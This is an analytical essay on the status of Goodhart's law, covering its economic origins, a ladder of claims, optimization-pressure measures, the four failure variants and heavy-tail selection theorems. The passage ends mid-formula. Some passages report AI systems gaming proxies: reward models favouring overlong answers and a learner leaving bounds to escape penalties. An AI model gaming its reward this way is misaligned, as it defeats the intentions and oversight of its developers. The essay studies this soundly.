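# Goodhart's law: theorem, empirical regularity or folk wisdom?

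## What Goodhart's law says and what would make it a law

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines optimize it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made a remark to that effect in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply. People have since applied it to school tests, crime statistics and university audits. It has become a standard warning in artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers often train a system to score well on a measurable stand-in for what they want. Some arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe use the law as a premise. In these arguments, a powerful system will pursue some measure, which will diverge from what people value, with disastrous results.

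How far an argument can rely on Goodhart's law depends on what sort of claim the law is, and researchers have not settled that. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi still call it an adage, though they describe recent efforts to formalise it and to separate the cases in which optimizing a measure helps from those in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) offer their own formalisation in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, but also introduce the law as an adage.

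An everyday case supplies the vocabulary. A visitor to an unfamiliar city wants a good dinner. The quality of the meal is her goal, G. She cannot taste the food in advance, so she goes by the average star rating on a review site, which is her proxy, M. The difference between the two is the error, so that M = G + error. A pretty view adds to the error, and so does a free dessert for anyone who posts five stars. Optimization pressure is how hard she pushes on the proxy. If she compares two places on her street and takes the better-rated one, the pressure is light; if she sorts the whole city by rating and takes the top entry, it is heavy. Heavier pressure favours good food, but it also favours flattering errors, since both raise the rating. And once enough diners choose this way, restaurant owners start to work on the rating itself. (These are different mechanisms, and there are at least four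 of them.)

### From a joke about money to a general law

In 1970 Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, and his colleague Andrew Crockett estimated how the British public's demand for money depended on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable. In a second Bank paper, Price judged equations of this type accurate enough to guide monetary policy. The Bank lifted its direct controls on bank lending in 1971, partly because the equations had looked stable, and over the next two years the broad money stock grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. By 1974 another Bank paper, Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, was re-examining the earlier findings in light of this growth.

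By 1975, Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), similar equations had broken down in many countries. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years could explain some of that, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever definition of money a country's central bank had chosen as its target. At a conference in Sydney that year, he therefore offered "Goodhart's Law": "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He writes that he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and that he never expected people to use it seriously.

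Others had the idea at about the same time. The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark. Campbell proposed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the social process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to disadvantaged children's gains in test scores taught them the answers to items on the final test. Campbell put forward his "pessimistic laws" for the American scene at least, called his evidence mostly anecdotal, and named indicators that seemed fairly immune, such as the census and the cost-of-living index.

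The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, uses wedding rings to illustrate what the two arguments have in common. Suppose that sales of rings predict births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births might then restrict the sale of rings. Couples would marry without them, or have children without marrying, and the correlation would vanish. The correlation was not spurious, but it depended on customs that held while statisticians were collecting the data. Lucas argued that a government cannot use relationships estimated under one policy to predict what will happen under another, because people adapt to the new policy. But he also proposed a solution, which was to build people's likely reactions into the analysis. Steele finds Goodhart's version more pessimistic and suspects some exaggeration for effect. Goodhart thinks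 his law contains the core of Lucas's critique and a little more, since the authorities who set a target also have a motive to distort their own conduct so that they can report success.

The wording most people quote came two decades later, from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in a chapter on the history of accountability titled *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on the audit of British universities, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

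These sentences make different claims. Goodhart's is about a statistical relationship, and the word "tend" allows for relationships that hold. He has also retold the remark without "tend", saying that the regularity will collapse. Lucas was concerned with prediction when policy changes. Campbell's law describes a gradual effect, in which more use brings more corruption, whereas Hoskin and Strathern describe an abrupt change when a measure becomes a target. Hoskin wrote "every"; Strathern dropped the word, but most readers still take the claim as universal.

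The wordings above differ even more over what goes wrong. Strathern's example was examinations, which become worse at distinguishing between students as good results come to be expected. Results can lose information in this way even if the students know more than any year group before them. Only Campbell's second clause covers damage to the underlying goal. A measure can become unreliable while policy still achieves its goal, as happened in Britain after 1979, when the Thatcher government centred its strategy on a target for broad money. Broad money overshot the target, and its link with nominal incomes proved unreliable, much as Goodhart had warned. Inflation still fell at roughly the pace the government wanted, under high interest rates and a strong pound, though there was also a short, sharp fall in output.

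### A ladder of claims

The table lists the claims known as Goodhart's law in order of strength. The right-hand column uses the earlier example of the visitor and her dinner.

| Rung | Claim | In the restaurant example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The proxy overstates the goal | The top-rated place is good, though not as good as its rating |
| 2 | The proxy stops being informative | Among the places at the top of the list, the rating no longer tells better from worse |
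| 3 | The goal stops improving | A search of more of the city finds higher ratings and no better meals |
| 4 | The goal falls from its peak | The best-rated place in the city is worse than the best-rated place on her street |
| 5 | The goal ends below where it started | She would have eaten better by walking into a restaurant at random |
| 6 | The result is catastrophic | The meal poisons her |

Nearly any choice based on a noisy measure will produce rung 1, because a high score is partly luck. The visitor on this rung has still gained from using the ratings. Much of what people call Goodhart's law in daily life is only rung 1.

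A proxy can lose information, as on rung 2, and still select good cases. If the hundred best-rated restaurants all score 4.9, the rating cannot rank them, but all hundred may be excellent. So a proxy can reach rung 2 without reaching rung 3, and the disappearance of a correlation among the selected cases does not show that the selection did no good. Strathern's wording, taken literally, goes no further than rung 2, and neither does Goodhart's 1975 remark.

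From rung 4 upward, optimization does harm. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy still rises while the goal falls, and the breaking point is the pressure at which the fall begins. A person on rung 4 has pushed too far but may still be better off than when she started, and the remedy is to stop earlier. On rung 5, she would have been better off not optimizing the proxy at all. Rung 6, catastrophe, does not follow from rung 5, where the harm may be only a dinner slightly worse than a random one. Catastrophe requires further premises about how much is at stake and whether anyone can reverse the loss, and these premises have nothing to do with measurement. An argument for AI catastrophe that rests on Goodhart's law therefore needs support for the top of the ladder beyond the evidence for the bottom.

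### Theorem, regularity or folk wisdom

A claim on any rung can have one of several kinds of backing. One is a theorem, which follows from stated assumptions and is certain only where they hold. Nearly half a century after his joke, Goodhart co-wrote a paper with a result of this kind. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a scoring formula to unmanipulated past data and then publishes it, as a lender might with a credit score. Future applicants shift their inputs to raise their scores, at a cost that grows with the square of the shift. Each applicant moves each input in proportion to its weight in the formula. If c is the cost parameter, every score is too high by the sum of the squared weights divided by c.

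This is rung 1, with the exact size of the effect. But because all applicants face the same costs, their scores all rise by the same amount. The ranking doesn't change, and a statistician who knows c can restore accuracy by subtracting a constant, so the model never reaches rung 2. The applicants still waste effort on manipulation that gains them nothing. Like any theorem, the result depends on its assumptions. Hennessy and Goodhart point to a related model by the economists Frankel and Kartik, in which applicants differ and the bias no longer goes away.

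An empirical regularity is justified by observations over a known range of cases, which measure how often it holds. Preferably, it also has a functional form, i.e. an equation that fits old cases and gives correct numbers for new ones. It can fail outside its range, but a reader knows the range and how often to expect a failure within it.

Folk wisdom gives advice without specifying when it applies. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound, and they coexist because neither specifies when to follow it. If Goodhart's law is folk wisdom, people may do well to remember it whenever they set a target, but they could not use it to derive what will happen to a particular target.

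Philosophers of science have long asked whether a claim with exceptions can be a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes the traditional view, in which a law of nature is a true universal statement that also supports counterfactuals, meaning that it covers what would happen in cases that never arise. Newton's second law is the standard example. On this view a law allows no exceptions, so a single proxy that stayed good under pressure would refute Hoskin's claim about "every measure".

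Outside fundamental physics, hardly any generalization passes that test. A rise in demand for a good raises its price, unless the government has fixed the price. Lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, with exceptions. Many philosophers regard such statements as ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") laws. These laws allow exceptions only where something has interfered, and people can still use them to explain, predict and intervene.

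A mere generalization only summarizes the cases so far. Suppose every proxy in a collection of notorious proxies failed. The generalization that they all failed is true without exception, but it gives no reason to think the next proxy will fail, because the others were included for having failed. A generalization that only most proxies failed allows for exceptions, but it still gives no basis for predicting what would happen to a new one.

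Most defenders of Goodhart's law would presumably settle for a ceteris paribus law. Such laws face a dilemma that the philosopher Marc Lange traced to Carl Hempel. Without its escape clause, the law is false because there are exceptions, but a clause that excludes every possible interference threatens to leave only the empty claim that something happens except when it does not. Goodhart's law is highly vulnerable to this problem. If someone produces a proxy that held up, a defender can reply that nobody had pushed it hard enough, or that it must have been an unusually good proxy. If the only sign of "hard enough" is that the proxy failed, no observation could count against the law.

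Philosophers have proposed several ways to interpret "other things being equal", and these correspond fairly well to the standings above. The first is to list the excluding conditions in full, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a definite clause. The law then becomes strict within its conditions, and a theorem about proxies has exactly this form. The second is to read the phrase as "normally", and normality as a high probability, which turns the law into a claim about frequency that someone has to measure. The third is to make a comparison by raising one quantity, holding everything independent of it fixed, and seeing whether another quantity changes. A randomized experiment can test a comparative law even when the experimenter does not know all the other factors. If none of these interpretations is available, nobody can complete the clause, as in "birds can fly", where the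 list of things that might ground a bird has no end. A Goodhart's law with only that kind of clause would be folk wisdom, however often it turned out to be right.

### Measuring optimization pressure

Testing the law requires a measure of optimization pressure that does not depend on the outcome. Without one, a defender of the law can dismiss a counterexample by saying that nobody pushed hard enough. Such a measure exists for best-of-n selection, a simple method that draws n options at random, scores each with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. A visitor who looks up 64 random restaurants and books the best-rated is doing best-of-64. In AI, the options are usually answers that a language model has generated to the same question. The AI company OpenAI uses the method in a post on the mathematics of the law because it is simple to analyse and still competitive with more elaborate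 ones. WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions with the help of a web browser, did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself towards higher scores. Even best-of-4 raised human preference for the answers considerably, so light pressure on a proxy can improve results considerably.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far optimization has moved the distribution of outcomes from where it began. If p(x) is the probability of option x before optimization and q(x) is its probability afterwards, the KL divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over options drawn from q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the simplest case, a person accepts the first option that falls within a fixed fraction f of all options. The divergence is then -log f, which is about 4.6 nats if the person accepts only the top 1 percent.

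For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n - (n-1)/n if no two options tie on the proxy. To derive this, we can place every option on a scale u from 0 (worst by the proxy) to 1 (best), so that a random draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws then has density n·u^(n-1). The KL divergence is the average of this density's logarithm, log n + (n-1)·log u, over best-of-n draws. The average of log u is -1/n, which gives the formula. Best-of-1 involves no optimization, so its divergence is zero. The divergence is about 0.6 nats for best-of-4 and about 3.2 for best-of-64.

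The formula contains neither the goal nor the error, so an experimenter can state the pressure before looking at any outcomes and then measure what happened to the goal. One large batch of scored samples is enough for many values of n, since each sample can be weighted by how often it would have won in a random subset of size n. A plot of the average goal against nats then shows the middle rungs of the ladder. The curve goes flat on rung 3, turns down on rung 4, and drops below its starting height on rung 5. All of this requires access to the true goal or a stand-in for it, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than in practice.

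This measure of pressure has limits. Best-of-n cannot apply much pressure, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. On tasks such as summarizing text, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence. At small divergences, best-of-n gains more of the goal per nat than reinforcement learning does, so the point at which the true objective starts to fall under one method does not carry over to the other. There is also no obvious way to compute the divergence when one cannot write down the distributions before and after optimization, as with the Thatcher government's pressure on the money supply.

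## Four different ways in which a proxy fails

Optimization can spoil a proxy in several ways, some much more harmful than others. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished four of them in a blog post: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. David Manheim then helped him turn the post into a paper, as Garrabrant explained in MIRI's *New paper* (2018).

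*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal, G, and its proxy, M, under optimization. In the basic set-up, a regulator is anyone who wants a high G but can see only M. The regulator sets a threshold and accepts only the options that score above it on M, so a higher threshold means more optimization pressure. This set-up is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects arise when the regulator also intervenes in the system, and adversarial effects arise when someone with different goals takes part.

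### Regressional

In the model of the regressional effect, M equals G plus normally distributed noise. As with the restaurant ratings, options that pass a high threshold tend to have both high G and noise that raised their scores, so they are good, but not as good as their scores suggest.

Suppose an employer tests job applicants, and each score is the sum of ability (G) and luck on the day (the error). Ability and luck are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their variances are 4 and 1, so scores have a variance of 5. To predict ability, the employer multiplies the score by the covariance of ability and score, divided by the variance of scores. Because luck is independent of ability, that covariance equals the variance of ability, and the multiplier is 4/5, or 0.8. Applicants who score 5 therefore have an average ability of 4 and average luck of 1. Those who score 10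 have an average ability of 8 and average luck of 2.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula for the goal's share of an above-average score, Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(error)). The formula is exact when goal and error are independent and normal, and approximately right for independent errors with other distributions if the errors are small enough.

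Harder selection widens the gap between score and ability. If the employer takes the best of 4 applicants, the winner's score averages about 2.3 and her ability 1.8. With the best of 64, the score averages about 5.2 and the ability 4.2, so both the gap and the ability more than double. Gao and colleagues point out that, under these assumptions, the goal always rises with the proxy if there is no other effect. The assumption of normal error matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds a much stronger effect when extreme errors are common enough.

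Statisticians call the basic phenomenon regression to the mean. If the applicants who scored 5 sit a second test of the same kind, with fresh luck, they will score 4 on average, even though their ability hasn't changed and nobody has gamed the test.

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that decision makers who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that erred upwards. In one example, three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so that is the expected disappointment. With thirty such options it would be about 2.

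The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced the mistake to the simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first printed. At three standard deviations it is only 0.07, and the decision maker picks the best option 98 percent of the time. The expected disappointment is greatest when the three options are equally good, but in that case no other choice would have been better.

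Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the average, as the employer does when she multiplies by 0.8. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction changes her expectations but not her choice. If some are noisier than others, it can change her choice too. Suppose another applicant scored 6 on a noisier test, with an error variance of 4. The multiplier for that test is 4/8, or 0.5, so his expected ability is 3. The employer should prefer the applicant who scored 5 on the less noisy test, whose expected ability is 4.

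The problem also occurs in online experiments, where companies test changes on some of their users, keep the changes that did best and use the same data to estimate the benefit. Mudd and colleagues (2025) describe how this inflates the estimates, more so when the data are noisy and the selection threshold is high, and propose a Bayesian correction.

The employer can correct the overestimate if she knows the two variances, but her hires will still be worse on average than if she could see ability directly. If she could, her hire's ability would average about 4.7 instead of 4.2 with the same 64 applicants. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four. They also consider it unavoidable with any inexact metric, which is true of the worse hires but not of the overestimate.

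### Extremal

An extremal effect occurs when selection reaches options unlike the ones people based the proxy on. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In the first, model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that was accurate enough over the range people had observed.

Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. A reward model learns from people's preferences to score an AI system's answers. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may score longer answers higher at any length. As an invented example, suppose that an answer of L words has a quality of L - L²/1000, and that the raters saw only answers of up to 100 words. Over that range, a proxy of one point per word is never off by more than 10 points. But quality peaks at 250 points, for an answer of 500 words. At 1,000 words, quality is back to zero while the proxy gives 1,000 points, and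 beyond that quality is negative. This example has no noise, so the Bayesian correction for luck would not help. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

The other kind is a change in regime, where a correct relationship stops holding beyond some boundary. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, which breaks the usual link between readings and storm damage. In the simple model, G = M + x as long as M is at most a, and G = M + y beyond that. If y is smaller than x, the goal drops by x - y at the boundary. But in this model the goal then rises one for one with the proxy again, so a regulator who pushed the proxy far enough would make up the loss. Lasting harm requires a relationship that keeps getting worse, as with answer length.

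### Causal

A school that awards scholarships to the pupils with the best marks will mostly find pupils who know a lot. A teacher who alters the marks raises them without teaching anybody anything. The school selects among marks that knowledge helped to produce, while the teacher intervenes on the marks themselves. Manheim and Garrabrant call the teacher's method metric manipulation. In their model, the regulator sets the metric M to a chosen value, and M then carries no information about the goal G.

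An intervention can also break the link at an earlier step in the causal chain. Knowledge leads to good written answers, which lead to good marks, so a teacher can raise marks without improving knowledge by handing out model answers for pupils to memorize. Or the teacher can act on a cause that the goal and proxy share. If two tests both reward general test-taking skill, and a teacher drills that skill until all the pupils have it, any remaining correlation between the tests must come from other factors and will probably be lower.

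Causal effects can make a proxy fail even when the person using it understands them. Someone may use an excellent model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Many windmills in one area will slow the wind there enough to invalidate the model, even if the builder foresaw this.

The harm varies a good deal. Altering marks does not change pupils' knowledge, which is rung 3 of the ladder in the previous section. An intervention sets back the goal only if it uses up something the goal needed, such as lesson time. Manheim and Garrabrant note that intervening on a shared cause need not make the overall outcome worse than no optimization, though extreme interventions can achieve less than moderate ones.

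### Adversarial

In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi, who feared bubonic plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) recount what followed in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. Deliveries grew exponentially, but the number of rats underground seemed unaffected. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead, and residents began to see live rats without tails. Some people bred rats for the bounty and released them when the programme ended, and the rat population surged. This left the city worse off than if it had never paid for rats, which is rung 5.

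Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a similar story about colonial India that may not be true. In their model, the agent adds the regulator's metric to its original goal. A resident of Hanoi who had wanted money now also wanted rat tails, so he looked for a way to produce them that the officials had overlooked, such as breeding rats.

Adversaries can also do damage without any incentive from the regulator. Here the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus an error X, and the agent selects first, using the agent's own goal multiplied by X. For instance, a clerk who wants a friend to win a contract draws up the shortlist, knowing that his boss will pick the bid that looks best on paper. He keeps friends whose bids look better than they are and strangers whose bids look worse, since the product is positive in both cases. The boss then chooses freely and probably picks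 a friend. If X averages zero and is unrelated to friendship, the clerk's rule has no correlation with his goal across all the bids, and the correlation appears only after the boss chooses.

The agent in these cases works through the other three mechanisms, by adding to the noise, pushing the system into unfamiliar conditions, or intervening on a cause. Manheim has since argued that every failure with several agents could also occur with one, and that conflicting goals or poor coordination bring it on. If so, "adversarial" differs from the other three categories because it identifies who is putting pressure on the proxy rather than how the proxy fails.

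### One law or four

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the classes often occur together. In Hanoi, for example, the breeders were adversaries who used a causal intervention. Gao and colleagues treat the causal effect as a generalization of the regressional one, because in both cases something raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Campbell and Goodhart also seem to have described different classes. According to Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), Campbell was concerned with participants who exploit a metric, which is adversarial, whereas Goodhart had noticed that inferences about a system break down when the rules change, which sounds more causal.

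Nobody has shown that the list is exhaustive, and Garrabrant claimed only "at least" four. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that this would be hard to show, because some of the definitions are statistical and the adversarial one is about agents. It also suggests some possible new classes. In one example, a program learning to cross a room collected mostly negative rewards on the way. Walking out of bounds ended the attempt without a penalty, so the program learned to do that. The example is meant to show that a reward can have its maximum in the right place and still steer a learner away from it. But this looks more like a failure to optimize the proxy than a failure of the proxy.

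The same critic objects, more seriously, that the regressional effect is not Goodhart's law at all. A measure that was decent but imperfect before selection is still decent but imperfect afterwards, so it has not ceased to be a good measure. The example of the employer's test largely supports this. One more point of score predicts 0.8 more points of ability among the best applicants, just as it does among the rest. The correlation between score and ability does fall, from 0.89 among all applicants to about 0.53 among the top 1 percent, but only because the top scores lie close together, so luck accounts for more of the differences between them. The top 1 percent still have an average ability of 4.8, which is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy is firmly on rung 1, and at most partway to rung 2. The regressional effect, the only one that Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable,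 therefore hardly meets their own definition, which requires a collapse.

The other three effects can take the goal to rung 4 or 5, but only under further conditions. Extremal harm requires that the relationship between proxy and goal turn harmful at some point, and that the available options extend that far. Causal harm requires a way of raising the proxy that bypasses the goal and also lowers it. Adversarial harm requires someone with different aims and enough influence over the proxy. These conditions are common, but an imperfect proxy does not guarantee them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) likewise concludes that the four mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimization always lowers the goal.

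John and colleagues argue instead that there is a single phenomenon, which they call proxy failure. They argue that whenever a system uses an imperfect proxy to reward or select, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy worse, and they find examples in bureaucracies, addiction and the mating displays of animals. The agents in their account need not be conscious, but they must have more than one way to produce the proxy. The account therefore fits the residents of Hanoi but not the employer's applicants, who cannot produce luck.

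They also say that the proxy diverges from the goal only when nothing in the system counterbalances the pressure, and they accept that the failure is often partial. To predict a particular case, someone would have to identify the counterbalancing forces in advance and estimate their strength, and these will differ between a rat bounty and a peacock's tail. The single phenomenon they describe is therefore a tendency, and whether it does harm depends on the details of each mechanism.

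For this reason, it seems better to treat Goodhart's law as a family of effects than as one law. An argument that uses the law as a premise cannot combine the certainty of the regressional effect with the severity of the adversarial one.

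## The case that it is a theorem: selection under random error

The regressional effect has the simplest mathematics of the four. It did little damage when luck was normally distributed, but other kinds of luck give very different results. Since 2023, several groups have proved what happens to the goal as selection on a noisy proxy becomes ever stricter, and their theorems are the best case for treating Goodhart's law as mathematics.

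Most of them use the threshold model from the previous section, with M = G + error. The question is how E[G | M > m], the average value of the goal among options whose proxy exceeds the threshold m, changes as m rises.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability of exceeding some high value x, and the theorems depend on the proportional rate at which it shrinks as x grows. For a normal quantity, this rate increases with x. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the cases at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. For an exponential quantity with mean 1, the rate is constant, so 37 percent of the cases above any x also exceed x + 1. For a power law, the rate falls. If the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, then 51 percent of the cases above 4 exceed 5, and 97 percent of the cases above 100 exceed 101.

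A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) requires that e^(tx) times the probability of exceeding x grow without limit as x increases, for every positive t. All other distributions are light-tailed, including the exponential itself, which is an awkward borderline case.

When quantities have heavy tails, a very large sum of them tends to come almost entirely from one. Wealth has heavy tails, so if two strangers' fortunes add up to 10 billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Heights don't, so two strangers whose heights add up to 4.2 metres are probably both very tall. The proxy is the sum of the goal and the error, so with heavy tails a very high score tends to be nearly all goal or nearly all error.

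Suppose half the restaurants in a city are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0), and each rating includes an error unrelated to quality. The table gives the percentage of good restaurants among those whose rating exceeds the threshold. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

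| Threshold m | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 87 | 73 | 89 |
| 5 | 99 | 73 | 66 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | 73 | 58 |
| 100 | over 99.9 | 73 | 51 |

To pass a threshold of 10, a good restaurant needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 10. If errors are normally distributed, a good restaurant is almost 15,000 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so nearly every restaurant that passes is good. With exponential errors, the ratio is 2.7 at every threshold from 1 upward, so raising the threshold doesn't change the share of good restaurants among those that pass. With power-law errors, the ratio is only 1.37 at a threshold of 10 and falls to 1.03 at 100, where a good restaurant is hardly more likely to pass than a bad one.

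With the power-law error, the visitor does best if she selects very lightly. A threshold of 2 lets through 56 percent of restaurants, which is about 0.6 nats of optimization pressure. At a threshold of 100, only one restaurant in a million passes (13.8 nats), and she does little better than if she picked at random.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that this pattern holds generally for best-of-n selection when the goal has a highest possible value and the error is independent of it. As n grows, the average goal value of the selected option approaches the maximum if errors are normal, levels off between the average without selection and the maximum if they have exponential tails, and eventually returns to the average without selection if they are heavy-tailed.

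### Strong selection that achieves nothing

Many goals have no obvious maximum, and then the tail of the goal matters as well. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proved a theorem for this case. It assumes that:

- goal and error are independent, and the goal has a finite average;
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which power laws and log-normal distributions meet;
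- the goal's tail is lighter than the error's by somewhat more than a factor of m.

Under these assumptions, E[G | M > m] approaches E[G] as m grows, so in the limit the accepted options are on average no better than options picked at random.

The proof sorts the accepted options by their goal. It uses a cut-off h that grows along with m, but much more slowly.

1. Goals below -h are rare to begin with, and such an option needs an error above m + h to pass. These options hardly affect the average.
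2. For goals between -h and h, the error has to exceed some value between m - h and m + h. A heavy tail is so flat over that range that all these options have nearly the same chance of passing. The mix of goals among them therefore stays as it was before selection.
3. Goals between h and m - h pass only with a fairly large error as well. With a heavy-tailed error, two moderately large parts are a much rarer combination than a single extreme error.
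4. Goals above m - h need little help from the error, but the goal's lighter tail makes them much rarer than extreme errors.

Only the options in the second range count in the limit, and their average is the unselected average. The third assumption is needed for the last range, where an option with a goal value near m could raise the average a lot even if it were rare. Such an option has to be rarer than an extreme error by more than a factor of m.

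Under this theorem, strong optimization is useless but no worse than no optimization. Thomas and Kwa give a short argument for this. Suppose an option's error is x. The option passes if its goal exceeds m - x, and keeping only the goals above a cut-off can never lower their average. This is true for every x, so it is true for all the errors together. Therefore, as long as the error is independent of the goal, no threshold can make the accepted options worse on average than a random choice. In terms of the ladder, the goal can fall from its peak (rung 4) but not below where it started (rung 5). The word "catastrophic" in the title alludes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill entirely while learning a new one, and not to a catastrophe in the sense of rung 6.

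Thomas and Kwa also prove a converse. If the goal has no upper limit and the error's tail shrinks by an ever larger factor with each further unit, as a normal tail does, the average value of the goal rises without limit as selection on the proxy gets stronger. This holds whatever the tail of the goal, so someone with such a proxy has no reason to limit selection.

### Benign, weak and strong

Strathern's wording is about whether the measure stays good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang took this literally and calculated the correlation between proxy and goal among the options with the highest proxy scores. For normal goals and errors, the correlation falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. In the employer's case, it is still 0.35 among the top one in a million applicants. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, the correlation is exactly zero among options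 with proxy scores above a certain threshold.

With a power-law error and a bounded goal, the correlation turns negative before it fades to zero. Power-law errors that exceed some value x do so by an average amount proportional to x, which is x/2 for the error in the table. At a threshold of 10, the good restaurants that pass have an average error of 13.5 and an average rating of 14.5, while the bad ones have an average error and rating of 15. A bad restaurant needs a larger error to pass and then tends to exceed the threshold by more, so among the restaurants that pass, a higher rating is slight evidence that a restaurant is bad.

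El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from this. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal and heavy-tailed errors, it may be counterproductive to select more strictly than the top 49 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the warning does not apply to every heavy-tailed case. When they also gave the goal a power-law tail, lighter than the error's, the damage in their plotted example began only at about the top one in 4 million.

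They could not solve the case of a bounded goal with a log-normal error, so they relied on numerical calculations, in which the average goal rose, fell, and then rose again to a higher level than before. Gui and colleagues later proved a theorem that covers log-normal errors. It implies that this second rise cannot last, because the goal has to return to its unselected average under enough pressure.

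El-Mhamdi and Hoang called the law weak when the correlation is near zero and strong when it is negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "strong" similarly, for a negative correlation together with a falling goal. But the correlation can vanish while the goal keeps rising, as in the normal case, so Majka and El-Mhamdi define four outcomes mainly by where the average goal ends up.

| Outcome | Correlation of proxy and goal among accepted options | Average goal as the threshold rises |
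|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Approaches its minimum |

If the goal has no upper limit, "approaches its maximum" means it rises without limit. Benign Goodhart gets no further than rung 2. Weak Goodhart covers everything from a plateau just below the maximum to an outcome somewhat worse than a random choice. Read strictly, the definition of "weak" also includes the strong cases, but the labels are only useful if they are kept separate. The restaurant example with power-law errors is strong Goodhart under the older definition, because the correlation turns negative, but weak under the newer one, because half the restaurants that pass are still good.

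Majka and El-Mhamdi also summarize which tails lead to which outcome, both in earlier work that assumed independence and in their own work, which does not.

| Goal | Error | If independent | If not independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light tail | Light tail | Benign | Benign |
| Light tail | Heavy tail | Weak, and worse with a heavier error tail | Strong, and worse with a lighter error tail |
| Heavy tail | Light tail | No Goodhart | Not analysed |
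| Heavy tail | Heavy tail | Depends on which tail is heavier | Not analysed |

The first row is too optimistic. Suppose the goal is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent and exponential with mean 1, so both tails are light. At a high threshold, the chance that an option with goal g passes is proportional to e^g, and weighting the normal curve by e^g moves its mean from 0 to 1. This is weak Goodhart, because the average goal of the selected options stalls at 1 however strict the selection, although far better options exist. The outcome is benign only if the error's tail shrinks faster than an exponential. The right-hand column is also narrower than it looks, since each of its two entries comes from a single family of distributions.

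### When the error depends on the goal

In the first of those families, goal and error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the error with one sign in their model and with the opposite sign in their results. With M = G + error throughout, their formula is

E[G | M > m] ~ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

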